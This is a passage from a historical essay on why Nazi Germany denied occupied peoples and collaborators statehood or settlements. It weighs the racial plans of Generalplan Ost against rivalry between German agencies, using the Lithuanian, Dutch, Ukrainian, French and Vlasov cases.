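Generalplan Ost ("General Plan East") was a series of drafts that Himmler commissioned for the settlement of eastern Europe. On 7 October 1939 Hitler had put him in charge of Germanising the annexed parts of Poland, and he later extended this to other conquered territories. Himmler's chief planner was Konrad Meyer, a professor of agriculture in Berlin and an SS officer. The DFG's *Wissenschaft, Planung, Vertreibung* counts five versions between 1940 and 1943, four from Himmler's settlement office and one from the Reich Security Main Office, the SS headquarters for police and intelligence. (The DFG, Germany's main research funding body, had itself paid for much of the planning.) Rudawski (2017), of the Western Institute in Poznań, dates the planning from June 1941 to the spring of 1943, probably because he leaves out the earlier work on Poland.

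The numbers vary between versions of the plan. In November 1941 the Security Main Office planned to deport or kill 31 million people and keep 14 million as slave labourers. Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial institution, gives the population of the area as about 45 million, the sum of those two groups, and the number of German settlers as 10 million. But Heinemann (2021), in *Raumordnung im Nationalsozialismus*, gives almost five million settlers over 25 years for the version that Meyer sent to Himmler on 2 June 1942. The two settler figures may well come from drafts with different boundaries and timetables, in which case they don't contradict each other.

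Meyer also replaced his proposal to deport the inhabitants by force with a plan to move them onto collective farmland within the conquered area. According to the DFG, this would still have killed a large part of them, because he also planned enormous forced-labour projects and the emptying of the cities. Heinemann points out that Meyer's text does not use the words for extermination and starvation, and that he left people out of the later population figures. For the Leningrad region alone, he reduced the figure by three million without explaining where those people would go. Richard Evans, reviewing Mazower's book in the London Review of Books, writes that planners expected between 30 and 45 million Slavs to die of malnutrition and disease, a range that suggests how rough these estimates were.

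All versions of the plan assumed that the Jews would be gone. SS racial examiners would decide who among the remaining population had "good blood". Poles and Lithuanians who passed could stay and become German, and the planners meant to expel, enslave or starve most of the others. The plan left no room for national states, because a Lithuanian government with any real power would have controlled the land, the courts and the police, and would hardly have used them to replace Lithuanians with Germans.

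The SS began to carry out parts of the programme during the war. In 1942 and 1943 it drove about 50,000 Poles from the area around Zamość to Germanise it, and about 8,000 people died. Meyer himself inspected the settlement projects. In Poland as a whole, by the DFG's figures, the Germans expelled some 800,000 non-Jewish Poles to make room for settlers. Heinemann therefore has good reason to reject Meyer's claim, made to an American court in Nuremberg after the war, that he had done basic research for peacetime with no connection to the killing, though the court acquitted him on the main charges. If his claim were true, the drafts would be weak evidence of what awaited Germany's eastern helpers. But the full programme was meant for after final victory, and nobody can say how much of it Germany would have managed.

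### The Lithuanian Provisional Government

After the Soviet Union annexed Lithuania in 1940, a group of exiles in Berlin, the Lithuanian Activist Front, hoped to restore the state with German help. According to the historian Kasparavičius in *Lithuanian Political Illusions* (2017), the Front formed a Provisional Government on 22 April 1941, two months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, with Colonel Kazys Škirpa as nominal head. Kasparavičius also shows that part of Lithuania's diplomatic service in exile supported this strategy, including, for a time, the service's head, Stasys Lozoraitis.

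When Germany attacked, the Front started an uprising against the Soviets and announced the new government on Kaunas radio. Juozas Ambrazevičius, a literary historian, acted as prime minister in Škirpa's place. His government immediately tried to be useful to the Germans. Kasparavičius quotes its decision of 25 June to organise a police force in Kaunas and to send more partisans into the countryside against "gangs of Bolsheviks, Communists and Jews". The next day it asked the newly arrived German commandant to step up the "cleansing operation" and to let its partisans operate more widely.

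That same day the German army began to disarm the Front's fighters in Kaunas. The Germans set up their own civil administration for the Baltic region, the Reichskommissariat Ostland, instead of removing the government by force, and the ministers had less and less to govern. Defending History's *Full Translation of the Minutes of the 7 July 1941 “Provisional Government” Meeting* shows that two weeks into the war, Ambrazevičius and his colleagues noted a German order that all the Jews of Kaunas must move into a ghetto within a month. They also noted, wrongly, that the mass killing of Jews was coming to an end. The government dissolved itself on 5 August. The Front sent Berlin a memorandum of protest on 15 September, and the Germans banned the Front eleven days later.

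Germany had not promised Lithuania a state, so the Provisional Government's hope for one was one-sided, like that of the Ukrainian nationalists who also proclaimed a state in June 1941. On 16 July, while the Lithuanian ministers were still in office, Hitler told his inner circle that the whole Baltic area would become part of the Reich. The Provisional Government could not have changed this by collaborating more closely.

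It is less certain that race was the reason. The government lost its powers and dissolved itself before the Security Main Office had finished its draft of November 1941, and ten months before Meyer sent in his. Those documents cannot have caused its failure, although the wish for German land in the east was much older than either of them. The racial ranking of the Baltic peoples does not explain much either. Slavenas writes that the Nazis thought the Lithuanians the least promising of the three for Germanisation because of Polish influence and political quarrels with Germany, most recently over the port of Memel. The ranking was therefore partly political. The Latvians and Estonians, whom the Nazis ranked higher, did not get states either. Their rank affected only how many of them might become German as individuals.

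### Why kinship did not help the Dutch and Norwegians

The Dutch and Norwegians got much milder treatment because they stood near the top of the Nazi racial order. Hitler told Arthur Seyss-Inquart, his new Reichskommissar in the Netherlands, to behave sympathetically towards the Dutch and to take his wife along so that the couple could make friends socially. But the aim was for Seyss-Inquart to lead the Dutch into the Greater Germanic Reich "by soft hand", as von Frijtag Drabbe Künzel (2015) puts it.

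Himmler's SS believed that the Dutch were Germans by blood. On this view, their separate state was an accident of history, and a Dutchman who wanted to keep it did not yet understand that he was German. By this logic, the more closely a people was related to the Germans, the weaker its claim to a state of its own. The reasoning applied to Dutch and Norwegian fascists as much as to anyone else, and perhaps more, since they themselves insisted on the common blood.

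German leaders seldom told these peoples so openly. TIME reported during the war that Himmler, on a visit to Oslo, told Norway it could hope for no freedom even after a German victory. The magazine gave no source and plainly sided with the Norwegian resistance, so the report is weak evidence by itself. But it agrees with the record of Göring's meeting in June 1940, where the plan was to absorb Norway.

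### Mussert's league of Germanic peoples

Anton Mussert led the National Socialist Movement, or NSB, the main Dutch fascist party. After the war he called the party the Dutch people's insurance policy against a German victory, and said that without it Germany would undoubtedly have annexed the country. *Anton Musserts verzekeringspolis voor Nederland* (van den Berg, 2017), a Leiden master's thesis, gives the fullest account of his efforts among the sources used here. It draws on his memoranda to Hitler, published SS files and his postwar writings. Mussert had strong reasons after the war to exaggerate what Hitler had promised him, and he is the only witness to some of the promises.

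The occupation began badly for Mussert. He learned from a newspaper that Hitler had appointed Seyss-Inquart. Hitler was furious about Quisling's failed coup in Norway, which made the Germans wary of putting another local fascist in charge, and Hitler did not mention the NSB in his instructions. On 9 June 1940 Gottlob Berger of the SS told Mussert that Hitler had ordered a Dutch SS regiment called "Westland". Mussert wondered in his diary whether the name meant annexation. In August he proposed that the Council of State, an old Dutch advisory body, name him regent so that he could negotiate peace with Germany. Seyss-Inquart refused.

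In a memorandum to Hitler dated 27 August 1940, Mussert proposed a League of Germanic Peoples, reaching from Norway to parts of Switzerland, with Hitler as its leader. The members would share an army and an economy, but each would keep its own state. The Dutch state would take in Flanders. Grunert (2012) explains in *Autoritärer Staatenbund oder nationalsozialistischer Großraum* that Mussert based the kinship of these peoples more on language and culture than on race, which allowed him to say that the Dutch were both Germanic and a separate nation. Quisling had a very similar scheme for Norway, and the Flemish National Union later took ideas from Mussert's.

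Mussert made concessions to get a hearing from Hitler. On 4 September he sent a telegram placing the fate of the Dutch people in Hitler's hands. A week later, after resisting for months, he agreed to set up a Dutch SS inside his own party, the NSB. Seyss-Inquart had offered to help him get an audience if he gave way to Himmler, who hoped the new organisation would convert the NSB from within to the idea of a single Reich.

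Hitler received Mussert on 23 September. According to the notes of Mussert's deputy, Van Geelkerken, Hitler liked the idea of a league and said that Seyss-Inquart would eventually help Mussert take over leadership of the Netherlands. DBNL's *Nederlandse SS opgericht* describes Hitler's enthusiasm for the league as moderate. Mussert came away believing that Hitler would take nothing from the Netherlands and was on his side against the SS, but like Pétain at Montoire, he had received only a vague promise.

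In September 1941 Mussert took maps from the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries to Göring to try to prove that the Netherlands had been independent of the Holy Roman Empire. Göring was not interested, and said that German and Dutch were the same to him. Seyss-Inquart made his own historical argument by giving Mussert a book of documents on four centuries of ties between the Netherlands and the Reich as a birthday present. The book weighed at least 15 kilos, according to tweedewereldoorlog.nl's *German Birthday Gift*.

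By then Mussert was also fighting Himmler, who wanted the Dutch SS to swear an oath of loyalty to Hitler personally. In a memorandum of July 1941 Mussert objected that the Netherlands would become a German colony if Germans decided how its police and schools should work. Seyss-Inquart did not pass the memorandum on. In December Mussert secretly swore an oath himself, to Hitler as leader of the Germanic peoples but not as German head of state, a distinction he thought protected Dutch independence. By his own account, Hitler promised in return never to ask him for anything that conflicted with Dutch interests. Even if Hitler said this, he did not say who would decide what those interests were.

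Quisling became minister president of Norway a few weeks later, and Mussert wanted a government too. In September 1942 Seyss-Inquart considered giving him one, and took the idea further after Mussert promised 300,000 Dutchmen for the eastern front. Hitler rejected the idea in October and said he would decide the fate of the Netherlands later. According to Mussert, the talks failed because he insisted on taking the police away from the SS.

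For his next audience with Hitler, on 10 December 1942, Mussert drew up a list of points. He wanted an unalterable statement of the position that the Dutch people and state would have in the new Europe. According to Bormann's record of the meeting, Hitler said that he could make no promises about the future and that Quisling's government had brought nothing but trouble. He also rejected the league, telling Mussert that a Reich made up of individual states would fall apart. According to Mussert's own record, Hitler also named him Leader of the Dutch People and undertook to decide nothing without discussing it with him first. Bormann left this out, but Seyss-Inquart soon confirmed the title in public, so Mussert had not invented it.

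After Mussert received his title, Seyss-Inquart decreed on 30 January 1943 that the German offices under him must get Mussert's agreement to their measures and appointments. Seyss-Inquart kept the final decision, though Mussert thought the decree gave him a veto. Mussert also named a secretariat of state, which the party newspaper presented as something like a cabinet, but Seyss-Inquart could ignore its advice.

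In June Mussert lost his temper at a closed meeting of party officials and called the Greater German policy imperialism. On 8 July Himmler told him that he had worked with Hitler for seventeen years and knew the main lines of his policy, and that Hitler had never hinted at a joint state of Dutch and Flemings. At their last meeting, in December 1943, Hitler told Mussert that he did not want to take away anyone's Dutch nationality but could not say how the Germanic tribes would come together.

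Van den Berg considers Mussert's four audiences with Hitler little more than formalities. Mussert went home satisfied each time, and to the end he would not admit that Hitler and Himmler wanted the same thing, because that would have meant he had done it all for nothing. He may have had doubts, since his secretary remembered him standing in front of Hitler's portrait and asking aloud whether he could trust him.

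Germany went further in Flanders. Hendrik Elias, who led the Flemish National Union from 1942, never met Hitler. After talking to Himmler in February 1944, he concluded that Himmler's policy was also Hitler's, which Mussert refused to accept. That July Hitler replaced the military administration in Belgium with a civilian one, and the Germans recognised DeVlag, the pro-annexation rival of Elias's party, as the only party in Flanders. In December Hitler made Flanders a province of the Reich. The Allies had already liberated nearly all of Belgium, so the annexation could take effect only if Germany reconquered it, but the decision is still good evidence that the policy of kinship led to annexation.

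### Slavic states and Germanic provinces

In The New Republic, István Deák, a historian of central Europe, raised an obvious difficulty for Mazower. If the Nazis despised the Slavs and meant to enslave or kill them, why did they have Slavic allies? Slovakia and Croatia each had a state of their own. Bulgaria had real sovereignty, and Germany accepted its decision to stay out of the war against the Soviet Union. The SS recruited thousands of Slavic-speaking volunteers, and Himmler could not decide whether the Ukrainians were Slavs or Aryans. Deák concludes that the Germans felt unqualified hatred only for the Poles and the Jews.

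Racial ranking alone did not predict which countries had their own governments in 1942. The Nazis admired the Norwegians and the Dutch but placed each under a Reichskommissar, while the Slovaks, whom they ranked lower, had ministers and an army. The Danes ranked with the Norwegians, yet they kept their king and parliament.

Mazower's defenders can reply that race determined what the Nazis finally intended for a people, even if Germany treated that people as convenience required during the war. Deák partly concedes this when he says that enslavement and killing might have been the final outcome. The Czechs are the best evidence for this view. Deák points out that Czech workers got the same rations as German ones and that the Germans deported no non-Jewish Czechs to the east. Yet Heinemann lists Bohemia and Moravia, where the Czechs lived, among the territories that Meyer's office wanted to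 Germanise in its later General Settlement Plan, so their wartime treatment was a poor guide to German intentions.

The Dutch case also supports the reply, since Hitler was polite to Mussert for three years while rejecting any union of separate states. The evidence from Norway is more mixed, because Hitler promised Quisling in 1943 that Norway would be independent.

The reply has much less evidence behind it for the Slovaks and Croats. The areas that Heinemann and the DFG describe do not include Slovakia or Croatia. Hitler did say in May 1943 that he wanted to clear away Europe's clutter of small states, presumably including these two, but he was objecting to small states, which had little to do with Slavs. Without a plan or an order, the claim that Germany would have turned on them after the war is a guess. No wartime evidence could refute it, because its supporters can attribute any good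 treatment of an ally to convenience.

Evans also thinks Mazower is too quick to dismiss the German officials and businessmen who spent 1940 working out a European economic order. In October of that year the Economics Ministry warned that "we cannot run an economy with subjugated nations". In the east, Rosenberg wanted independent states under German influence. Some people in Berlin did see reasons for an accommodation, though Evans agrees that they achieved very little and that before the end of 1940 Hitler and Goebbels were insisting that only Germany mattered. The plans to Germanise the east therefore did not by themselves remove every reason to compromise, but Hitler and Himmler rejected the reasons they heard.

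Evans also thinks that Mazower, by treating the murder of the Jews as part of a wider racial reordering, underrates how differently the Nazis thought of Jews and Slavs. They saw the Jews as a worldwide enemy that threatened Germany's survival, and the Slavs mainly as people in the way. Moses (2010), in *Mark Mazower. Hitler's Empire*, is more sympathetic to reading the Nazi state as an empire, but he acknowledges that most Holocaust historians put antisemitism at the centre. The distinction between Jews and Slavs helps to show how much the reply to Deák can explain. Germany went on killing Jews whose labour it badly needed, but it often delayed its racial aim for most Slavs when that was convenient. An aim that the Nazis were willing to postpone for years could have left room for a bargain that lasted as long as the war.

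So the racial plans explain why a settlement would not have lasted better than they explain why Germany refused to grant one. Hitler could have given Quisling his peace treaty in 1942 and broken it after the war. He may have refused partly because of his rule that nobody should do anything to obstruct the permanent order. Where he intended to settle or absorb a country, even a temporary national government would have built up ministries and an army that Germany would later have had to remove. He had no such plans for Slovakia, so a government there did not obstruct them. This accounts for Lithuania and the Netherlands, and probably for Norway, but not for Denmark, whose people the Nazis considered just as Germanic. It also does little to explain why France never got a peace treaty, since apart from Alsace-Lorraine and some schemes for the north, Germany did not plan to make the French into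 Germans.

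## Did rival German agencies make promises they could not keep?

Hitler's caution and the Nazis' racial plans may explain why he refused collaborators, but not why so many other Germans encouraged them. German officers had armed Ukrainians who wanted a state in Galicia, which Hitler meant to annex. He gave Pétain no terms at Montoire, yet within weeks his ambassador in Paris was listening to French proposals for an exchange. Historians often explain these contradictions by polycracy, or rule by rival authorities with overlapping powers.

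### How one office could offer what another controlled

A German office in an occupied country usually needed something from the local people, such as soldiers, policemen or quiet behind the front. It had little else to offer them, so its officials promised or hinted at political concessions. Often a different office controlled what they offered. An army commander might tell farmers that they would get their own land, even though a civilian governor would decide what happened to the farms. If the governor objected, the commander could not overrule him, because they answered to Hitler through separate chains of command. Only Hitler could settle the matter, and he tended to put it off or side with whoever opposed the concession, by which time the farmers had already done much of what the army wanted.

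The commander can make a promise he cannot keep without lying, since he may mean what he says and expect to win the argument in Berlin. The farmers cannot tell how much authority he has, and he may not know himself.

Germany had no central office that could have prevented such offers. Evans notes in the London Review of Books that it never set up an equivalent of the Greater East Asia Ministry, through which Japan governed its conquests. Madajczyk (1997), in *Razhajanja glede okupacijske politike v prvi polovici leta 1943*, a study of disputes over occupation policy in the first half of 1943, describes a propaganda ministry paper that blamed the lack of a central body for friction in the Netherlands, Norway and the Balkans. Its author thought too many people were making decisions, and estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the population in the occupied countries was hostile to Germany.

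If rivalry between German agencies was the main reason collaborators got so little, they should have got more when the agencies agreed. Where several agencies wanted the same concession and Hitler still refused it, the main cause must have been something else.

### The Lviv declaration

The Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists wanted an independent Ukraine, and Stepan Bandera led its more radical faction. German military intelligence, the Abwehr, wanted Ukrainians who could scout, interpret and carry out sabotage against the Soviet Union. Before the invasion, the Abwehr helped raise two battalions from the nationalists' followers, and one of them entered Lviv with German troops on 30 June 1941.

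That day Bandera's deputy, Yaroslav Stetsko, announced the restoration of the Ukrainian state at a meeting in Lviv and pledged that it would work closely with Nazi Germany. Stetsko became prime minister, and Kost Levytsky, an elderly politician with a much wider following, headed a council of seniors. Over the same few days, Ukrainian nationalists, German killing squads and local crowds murdered thousands of Jews in the city.

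Stetsko's government lasted less than two weeks. German police detained Bandera and Stetsko and took them to Berlin. Both refused to withdraw the declaration and spent most of the rest of the war in German custody. The Germans sent Lev Rebet, who had stood in for Stetsko as prime minister, to Auschwitz. On 1 August Germany attached Lviv and the rest of eastern Galicia to the General Government, the part of occupied Poland that it ruled without formally annexing.

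This looks like a clear example of polycracy, since one German organisation armed the nationalists and another arrested them. The Abwehr could hand out weapons and uniforms but had no power to recognise a state. It is uncertain what its officers said in private, and they may have promised nothing. But people armed by a great power can reasonably think that it accepts their cause. Bandera's followers seem to have hoped that the Germans would find it easier to accept an existing Ukrainian government than to remove it.

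The Ukrainian nationalists probably would not have got a state even if the Abwehr and the police had agreed. Hitler wanted Galicia for the Reich, and the Lithuanian government, just as eager to help, got no recognition either. The Abwehr's dealings explain how the nationalists came to Lviv with German help and high expectations, but Hitler's territorial plans better explain why they failed.

### Rosenberg and Koch

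Ukrainians who were disappointed in July could still hope for something from Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied eastern territories. He had gone to school in Riga and taken his final examinations in Moscow, and he considered himself the Nazi party's expert on the region. According to *Vlasov and the Russian Liberation Movement* (2009), a study of the Russians who fought on the German side, he wanted to reduce Russia to a state called Muscovy and surround it with semi-independent buffer states. These states, Greater Finland, Baltica, Ukraine and the Caucasus, would protect Germany from any future pressure from the east.

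Rosenberg's plan offered the Ukrainians much less than Bandera wanted. Rosenberg agreed that Germany should exploit the east for its own benefit, and he never worked out how anyone would run the buffer states. But Evans points out that he did not want to treat the whole conquered territory purely as something to exploit, and Ukrainians who cooperated with him might have got schools, local government and perhaps eventually a client state.

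In practice, Ukraine was governed by Erich Koch, the Nazi party leader of East Prussia, whom Hitler made Reichskommissar in 1941. Koch was nominally Rosenberg's subordinate, but at Hitler's meeting of 16 July Rosenberg said he was afraid that Koch would soon stop following his instructions. Göring replied that Rosenberg could not direct every step of the men he appointed, and that they had to work independently. Koch did ignore Rosenberg, who went on insisting on his rights as minister while other offices did work that was legally his.

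Koch ruled by terror, sent grain to Germany and had no interest in enlisting Ukrainians as partners. In March 1942, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Rosenberg was reduced to asking German officials not to call the occupied lands "colonial territory", because the term annoyed the inhabitants and helped Soviet propaganda. That April, Goebbels wrote in his diary that Ukrainians had at first welcomed Hitler as a liberator but that harsh treatment had changed their minds. In February 1944 one of Rosenberg's aides complained that the Germans had needed only a year to drive a friendly people into the woods as partisans.

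The dispute between Rosenberg and Koch made German policy in Ukraine incoherent. But Hitler had chosen Koch over Rosenberg's objection and kept him in the post. If Hitler had wanted Rosenberg's policy, he could have appointed someone who would carry it out. Evans says that Hitler, and Himmler even more, dismissed the idea that Ukrainians had any racial kinship with Germans, and saw them as people to use and then discard. So Rosenberg's ministry was too weak to prevail at least partly because Hitler did not share his aims.

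### Abetz and the Paris Protocols

In France, Otto Abetz was the official who encouraged collaborators most. He could not be a normal ambassador because France and Germany were still legally at war, but he took the leading part in political talks with Vichy. Böhme (1966), in *Deutschland und Frankreich im Zweiten Weltkrieg 1940 — 1944*, describes him as quite sincere. Abetz had come out of a youth movement that tried to reconcile the two countries after the First World War, and he wanted to complete the reconciliation by getting France to fight on Germany's side. He did not think Pétain's circle would ever do this, so he negotiated with Pétain's government in public while his friends in the Paris press attacked it.

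The German generals who administered occupied France did not want to interfere in French politics. They wanted order and were glad for Vichy to provide it. German economic offices also disagreed, as some wanted to remove French machinery while others wanted to place orders with the factories that needed it.

After Montoire, Abetz and Laval pressed for proper negotiations with Ribbentrop, who made one excuse after another. On 29 November and 10 December 1940, General Walter Warlimont of the armed forces high command met Laval, Darlan and the French war minister at the German embassy. The French were ready to retake the African colonies that had joined de Gaulle, and even considered attacking British possessions in West Africa. Laval said his government would need something to show the French public in return. He asked again for lower occupation costs (France's payments for the upkeep of German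 troops) and easier travel between the occupied and unoccupied zones. Abetz was the only German present with a political role, but Ribbentrop had given him no powers to negotiate, so he could only say that he personally understood and would pass the requests to Berlin.

Abetz's position fits the idea of polycracy, but the refusal does not. According to Böhme, the commander of the navy was among the first to argue for a new policy towards France that autumn, the commander of the army saw its advantages, and the armed forces operations staff took the initiative in pursuing it. With Abetz, that made four German offices in favour of a deal. Ribbentrop opposed it, encouraged by the impression that Hitler was not convinced either. Hitler liked the idea of bases in French Africa, but he held back for the same reasons as at Montoire.

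Böhme was a German general and had been chief of staff of the commission that supervised the armistice, so he may give the soldiers too much credit for good sense. But he supports his account with entries in the high command's war diary from September and October 1940, which were not written for postwar readers. He also reports that Abetz and the military authorities in France both tried to stop or soften the expulsions from Lorraine in November, and that Hitler approved the expulsions. This supports Kluke's suspicion that the order did not come from a local Nazi leader acting alone.

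Pétain dismissed Laval in December, and Admiral François Darlan became the leading minister in February 1941. An anti-British government came to power in Iraq in April and went to war with Britain in May. Germany could reach Iraq most easily through French-controlled Syria, which gave Darlan something new to offer, and he agreed to help. On 11 May he met Hitler at Berchtesgaden, where Hitler proposed that Germany match each French concession with one of equal value, according to an article on Darlan by Defense Media Network, a publisher of popular military history. Darlan told his cabinet that he had chosen collaboration because he saw no other way for France to remain a great power.

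He and Abetz signed the Paris Protocols on 27 May. The French undertook to

- let German aircraft use airfields in Syria, and hand over most of the French arms stored there for use in Iraq;
- let Germany supply its army in North Africa through the Tunisian port of Bizerte;
- provide facilities for German submarines at Dakar, in West Africa.

In return Germany was to release about 6,800 skilled French prisoners, cut the occupation costs from 20 million to 15 million Reichsmarks a day and ease travel between the zones. It had promised Darlan much the same concessions about three weeks earlier. A supplementary protocol dealt with the danger that the bases would draw France into war with Britain and the United States. Germany would make political and economic concessions that the French government could use to justify such a war to its own people. The two sides did not specify these concessions,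 which were the most important part of the German offer.

Neither government ratified the protocols, and accounts differ on how far the two sides carried them out. General Maxime Weygand, who commanded in French North Africa, came to Vichy in early June to oppose them. Darlan's government then told the Germans it would need large political concessions before applying the agreement. By that time the Iraqi government had collapsed. British and Free French forces invaded Syria on 8 June, which made the Syrian terms pointless, and two weeks later Germany attacked the Soviet Union.

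It is hard to say who let the protocols lapse. Darlan may have raised his demands because he wanted a real settlement, or because he wanted a way out after Weygand's protest. Defense Media Network notes that postwar accounts contradict each other and says he seems to have retreated, stalled and pushed ahead all at once. Either way, rival German offices did little to cause the failure. Hitler had proposed the exchange himself, and the military wanted the bases. Abetz did sign a supplementary promise that he had no authority to fulfill on his own, but it was Hitler who withheld the political terms Vichy asked for, as he had since Montoire.

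France's clearest grievance, which did not depend on Abetz, was that Germany broke a written promise in the armistice to let the French government move back to Paris. Böhme writes that the German side delayed the move and finally prevented it. The head of the German high command had signed the armistice with Hitler's full approval.

### Goebbels's proclamation to the eastern peoples

In the winter of 1942–43 the Red Army surrounded and destroyed a German army at Stalingrad, and several leading Nazis began to argue for treating the people of the east better. Even Seyss-Inquart, who governed the Netherlands, told Himmler in January 1943 that a new policy in the east could bring Germany a million soldiers.

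On 1 February 1943 Goebbels wrote in his diary that he would try to get Hitler's consent for a proclamation to the Soviet peoples. According to Madajczyk, he then discussed the text by telephone with General Kurt Zeitzler, the army chief of staff, who sent comments the following day. Goebbels knew that the German Foreign Office and Giuseppe Bastianini, a senior official in the Italian foreign ministry, held a similar view. He thought it best to take the proposal to Hitler with Rosenberg, whose ministry was responsible for the area.

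Rosenberg had more ambitious plans of his own and went to Hitler alone on 12 February. He reported on the proclamation without pressing for a decision. Hitler accepted "limited political collaboration" in the occupied Soviet territories, mainly with the Cossacks. He favoured them because he accepted a theory that they were descended from the Goths and so were not Slavs. Hitler would address the eastern peoples only after beginning a new offensive there, and he told Rosenberg to coordinate the matter with Goebbels.

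Goebbels had to settle for a circular, issued on 15 February, that told party propagandists to stop describing eastern peoples as cattle and barbarians. It also told them to say nothing about colonies, resettlement or Germanisation, because such talk helped the resistance and led to German deaths. The plans for the east did not change. When the top German official in the Czech lands praised the circular but went on threatening people with concentration camps, Goebbels wrote in his diary that one did such things but did not talk about them.

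Even this circular caused disputes. Hans Frank, who ran the General Government, put it into force for the Poles on 23 February without waiting for Berlin to confirm that it covered them. The police, who were already fighting Frank for control, objected. The Nazi party chancellery settled the dispute by ruling that Poles were not an "eastern people", and in March Frank's territory got weaker instructions. In the occupied Soviet Union, many officials found the circular excessive and followed it only partly or for show. The army and Rosenberg's ministry then tried to draft a general decree on how Germans should treat the conquered peoples, but could not agree on it.

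Rivalry weakened the case for a proclamation. If Goebbels, Rosenberg and Zeitzler had gone to Hitler together with a finished text, he might have found it harder to put them off. But many people were telling him the same thing. Madajczyk names Rosenberg, Goebbels, the army leadership, the armaments minister Albert Speer, the finance minister and a director of the Dresdner Bank among those who influenced the effort to change eastern policy. Hitler said he was waiting because Germany should speak only from a position of strength. Germany attacked again at Kursk in July 1943 and lost, and it never issued the proclamation.

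Himmler's experience with the Baltic countries is another reason to doubt that a united front would have succeeded. He controlled the police, the camps and the settlement programme, so few rivals could obstruct him. Yet Hitler also rejected his proposal to give the Baltic countries limited autonomy in exchange for Waffen-SS recruits.

### Vlasov's army

General Andrei Vlasov might have gained most from a proclamation. He had helped defend Kiev and then Moscow, where he led one of the Soviet armies that drove the Germans back. In the spring of 1942 he took over an army already running out of supplies in the swamps south of Leningrad. The Germans surrounded it and captured Vlasov on 12 July.

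Some Germans had been looking for a man like Vlasov. The army already had many Soviet prisoners and deserters working for it, some of them armed, and Field Marshal Brauchitsch had supported a small Russian unit because he believed it could make a vital contribution. Otto Bräutigam, a senior official in Rosenberg's ministry, argued in a memorandum that military units were not enough and that Germany needed a Russian "de Gaulle", a captured general who could lead a political movement against Stalin. *Vlasov and the Russian Liberation Movement* makes clear that most of these people thought German brutality was making the war harder to win and were not concerned about Russia's fate.

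Vlasov agreed to lead such a movement. Around the turn of 1943, German army propagandists dropped leaflets over Soviet lines in the name of a Russian Committee that existed only on paper. They also gave the Russians in German service badges of a "Russian Liberation Army", though these men served in scattered units under German command and Vlasov commanded none of them. In December 1942 the army leadership, with Rosenberg's support, asked permission to make real use of him. In April 1943 Goebbels complained in his diary about the failure to exploit Vlasov and blamed the central administration in Berlin for lacking political instinct.

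Hitler ruled out a Russian army on 8 June 1943, at a meeting in his house in the Bavarian Alps. Part of the stenographer's record survives in translation as *Extract from notes of a conference of Hitler, Keitel, and Zeitzler*. "I can only say: we will never build up a Russian army," Hitler told Keitel and Zeitzler, and called the idea a phantom. He said he would have to prop up such an army with Germans, and that Russians would be far more useful as workers in Germany, where they could free Germans to fight. He was especially worried about coal, because without more of it he would eventually be unable to produce ammunition. Zeitzler, who had helped Goebbels with the proclamation four months earlier, agreed that most deserters should go to Germany as workers.

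The conference notes also record an unnamed speaker ridiculing the idea of opening high schools in Ukraine. He says this would create a national Ukrainian state, when what he needs is someone to mend his workers' boots, because "the Jews are all gone". He calls Ukraine his own area, so Hitler may have been repeating what Koch had told him about his argument with Rosenberg.

The Vlasov case is the best, though imperfect, test of rivalry as an explanation. The army leadership, Rosenberg and Goebbels had all wanted to use Vlasov, but they wanted different things, and Hitler refused. Goebbels thought puppet governments would serve Germany well as a screen, and stressed that they should have no political significance. Rosenberg wanted to break up the country that Vlasov hoped to lead. The SS still opposed the project. It had published a notorious pamphlet about eastern "subhumans", and it issued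 more like it in the autumn of 1943.

Himmler changed his mind in 1944, after the Red Army had destroyed much of the German front in Belarus. He met Vlasov in September and agreed to let him form a political committee and some divisions. The Committee for the Liberation of the Peoples of Russia held its founding meeting in Prague on 14 November. The army began to form Vlasov's first division in December, and according to Ziemann, Germany finally acknowledged his force as independent that month. Vlasov took command of the force at the end of January 1945, roughly three months before Germany surrendered. The effort produced about 50,000 soldiers.

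Rivalry between agencies may partly explain Hitler's resistance, since he gave way once the SS stopped objecting. But Germany had also lost most of its eastern conquests by then, so Hitler no longer had a Russian empire to protect from Vlasov, and he needed soldiers badly. The SS's position and the military situation both changed within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. In June 1943, though, Hitler did not mention any objection from the SS. He talked about workers and coal, and about the German support that a Russian army would need.

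Rivalry between agencies cannot be the main reason Germany refused concessions to Vlasov in 1943 and to France in 1940, because enough important offices had wanted the concession in each case. Of the three cases, only Ukraine could be explained mainly by rivalry, since the responsible offices disagreed about what Ukrainians should get. Even there, rivalry may not have been the main cause, because Hitler had taken Koch's side.

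### Did Hitler control the rivalry?

Historians have long disagreed about how much of this confusion Hitler intended. Karl Dietrich Bracher thought it strengthened Hitler, because officials with overlapping powers depended on him to settle their disputes. Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen thought the competition between offices itself shaped policy and usually made it more extreme. In their view, Hitler often only approved what the strongest office had already begun to do. Mommsen even called him a weak dictator in some respects.

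Some of Hitler's remarks support Bracher. Evans quotes Hitler complaining that Germans expected a state to direct everything from the centre, while the English in India did the opposite, and concluding that nobody could rule such a huge empire from Berlin. He clearly preferred to leave much to men like Koch. But this preference does not prove that he deliberately set his officials against one another.

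What happened to Goebbels's circular fits Broszat and Mommsen's view better. Himmler passed it on to the SS and police with a note that they must follow it. He had spoken with Hitler that day, so Madajczyk thinks Hitler had probably approved it. Officials across the east still ignored much of it, even though Hitler may have wanted the milder language it called for.

Hitler had much firmer control over political status. No German office ever gave an occupied people a government or a treaty against his wishes, and officials whose proposals he rejected soon fell into line. Ribbentrop, who had planned a European confederation, is one example. In the spring of 1943 the Italians were urging Germany to publish a European Charter to give the smaller nations some hope. On 10 June, a few weeks after Hitler's speech against small states, Ribbentrop told the Italian ambassador that Germany could impose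 its will on Europe only by force. He said Germany had tried the other approach in 1916, when it announced a Polish state in the hope of getting Polish soldiers, and had been cheated.

Ian Kershaw's idea of "working towards the Führer" offers a way to combine the two views. He argues that Nazi officials tried to guess what Hitler wanted and competed to provide it. Koch was good at this, and he could be as brutal as he liked in Ukraine and be fairly sure that Hitler would back him against Rosenberg, his own minister. Rosenberg and Abetz had either misjudged what Hitler wanted or did not want to provide it, and had to hope that he would change his mind. On this reading, the rivalry was fiercest over how to treat people from day to day, including their food, their schools and whether German officials insulted them. It had much less effect on whether they would get a state.

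### Why collaborators kept believing

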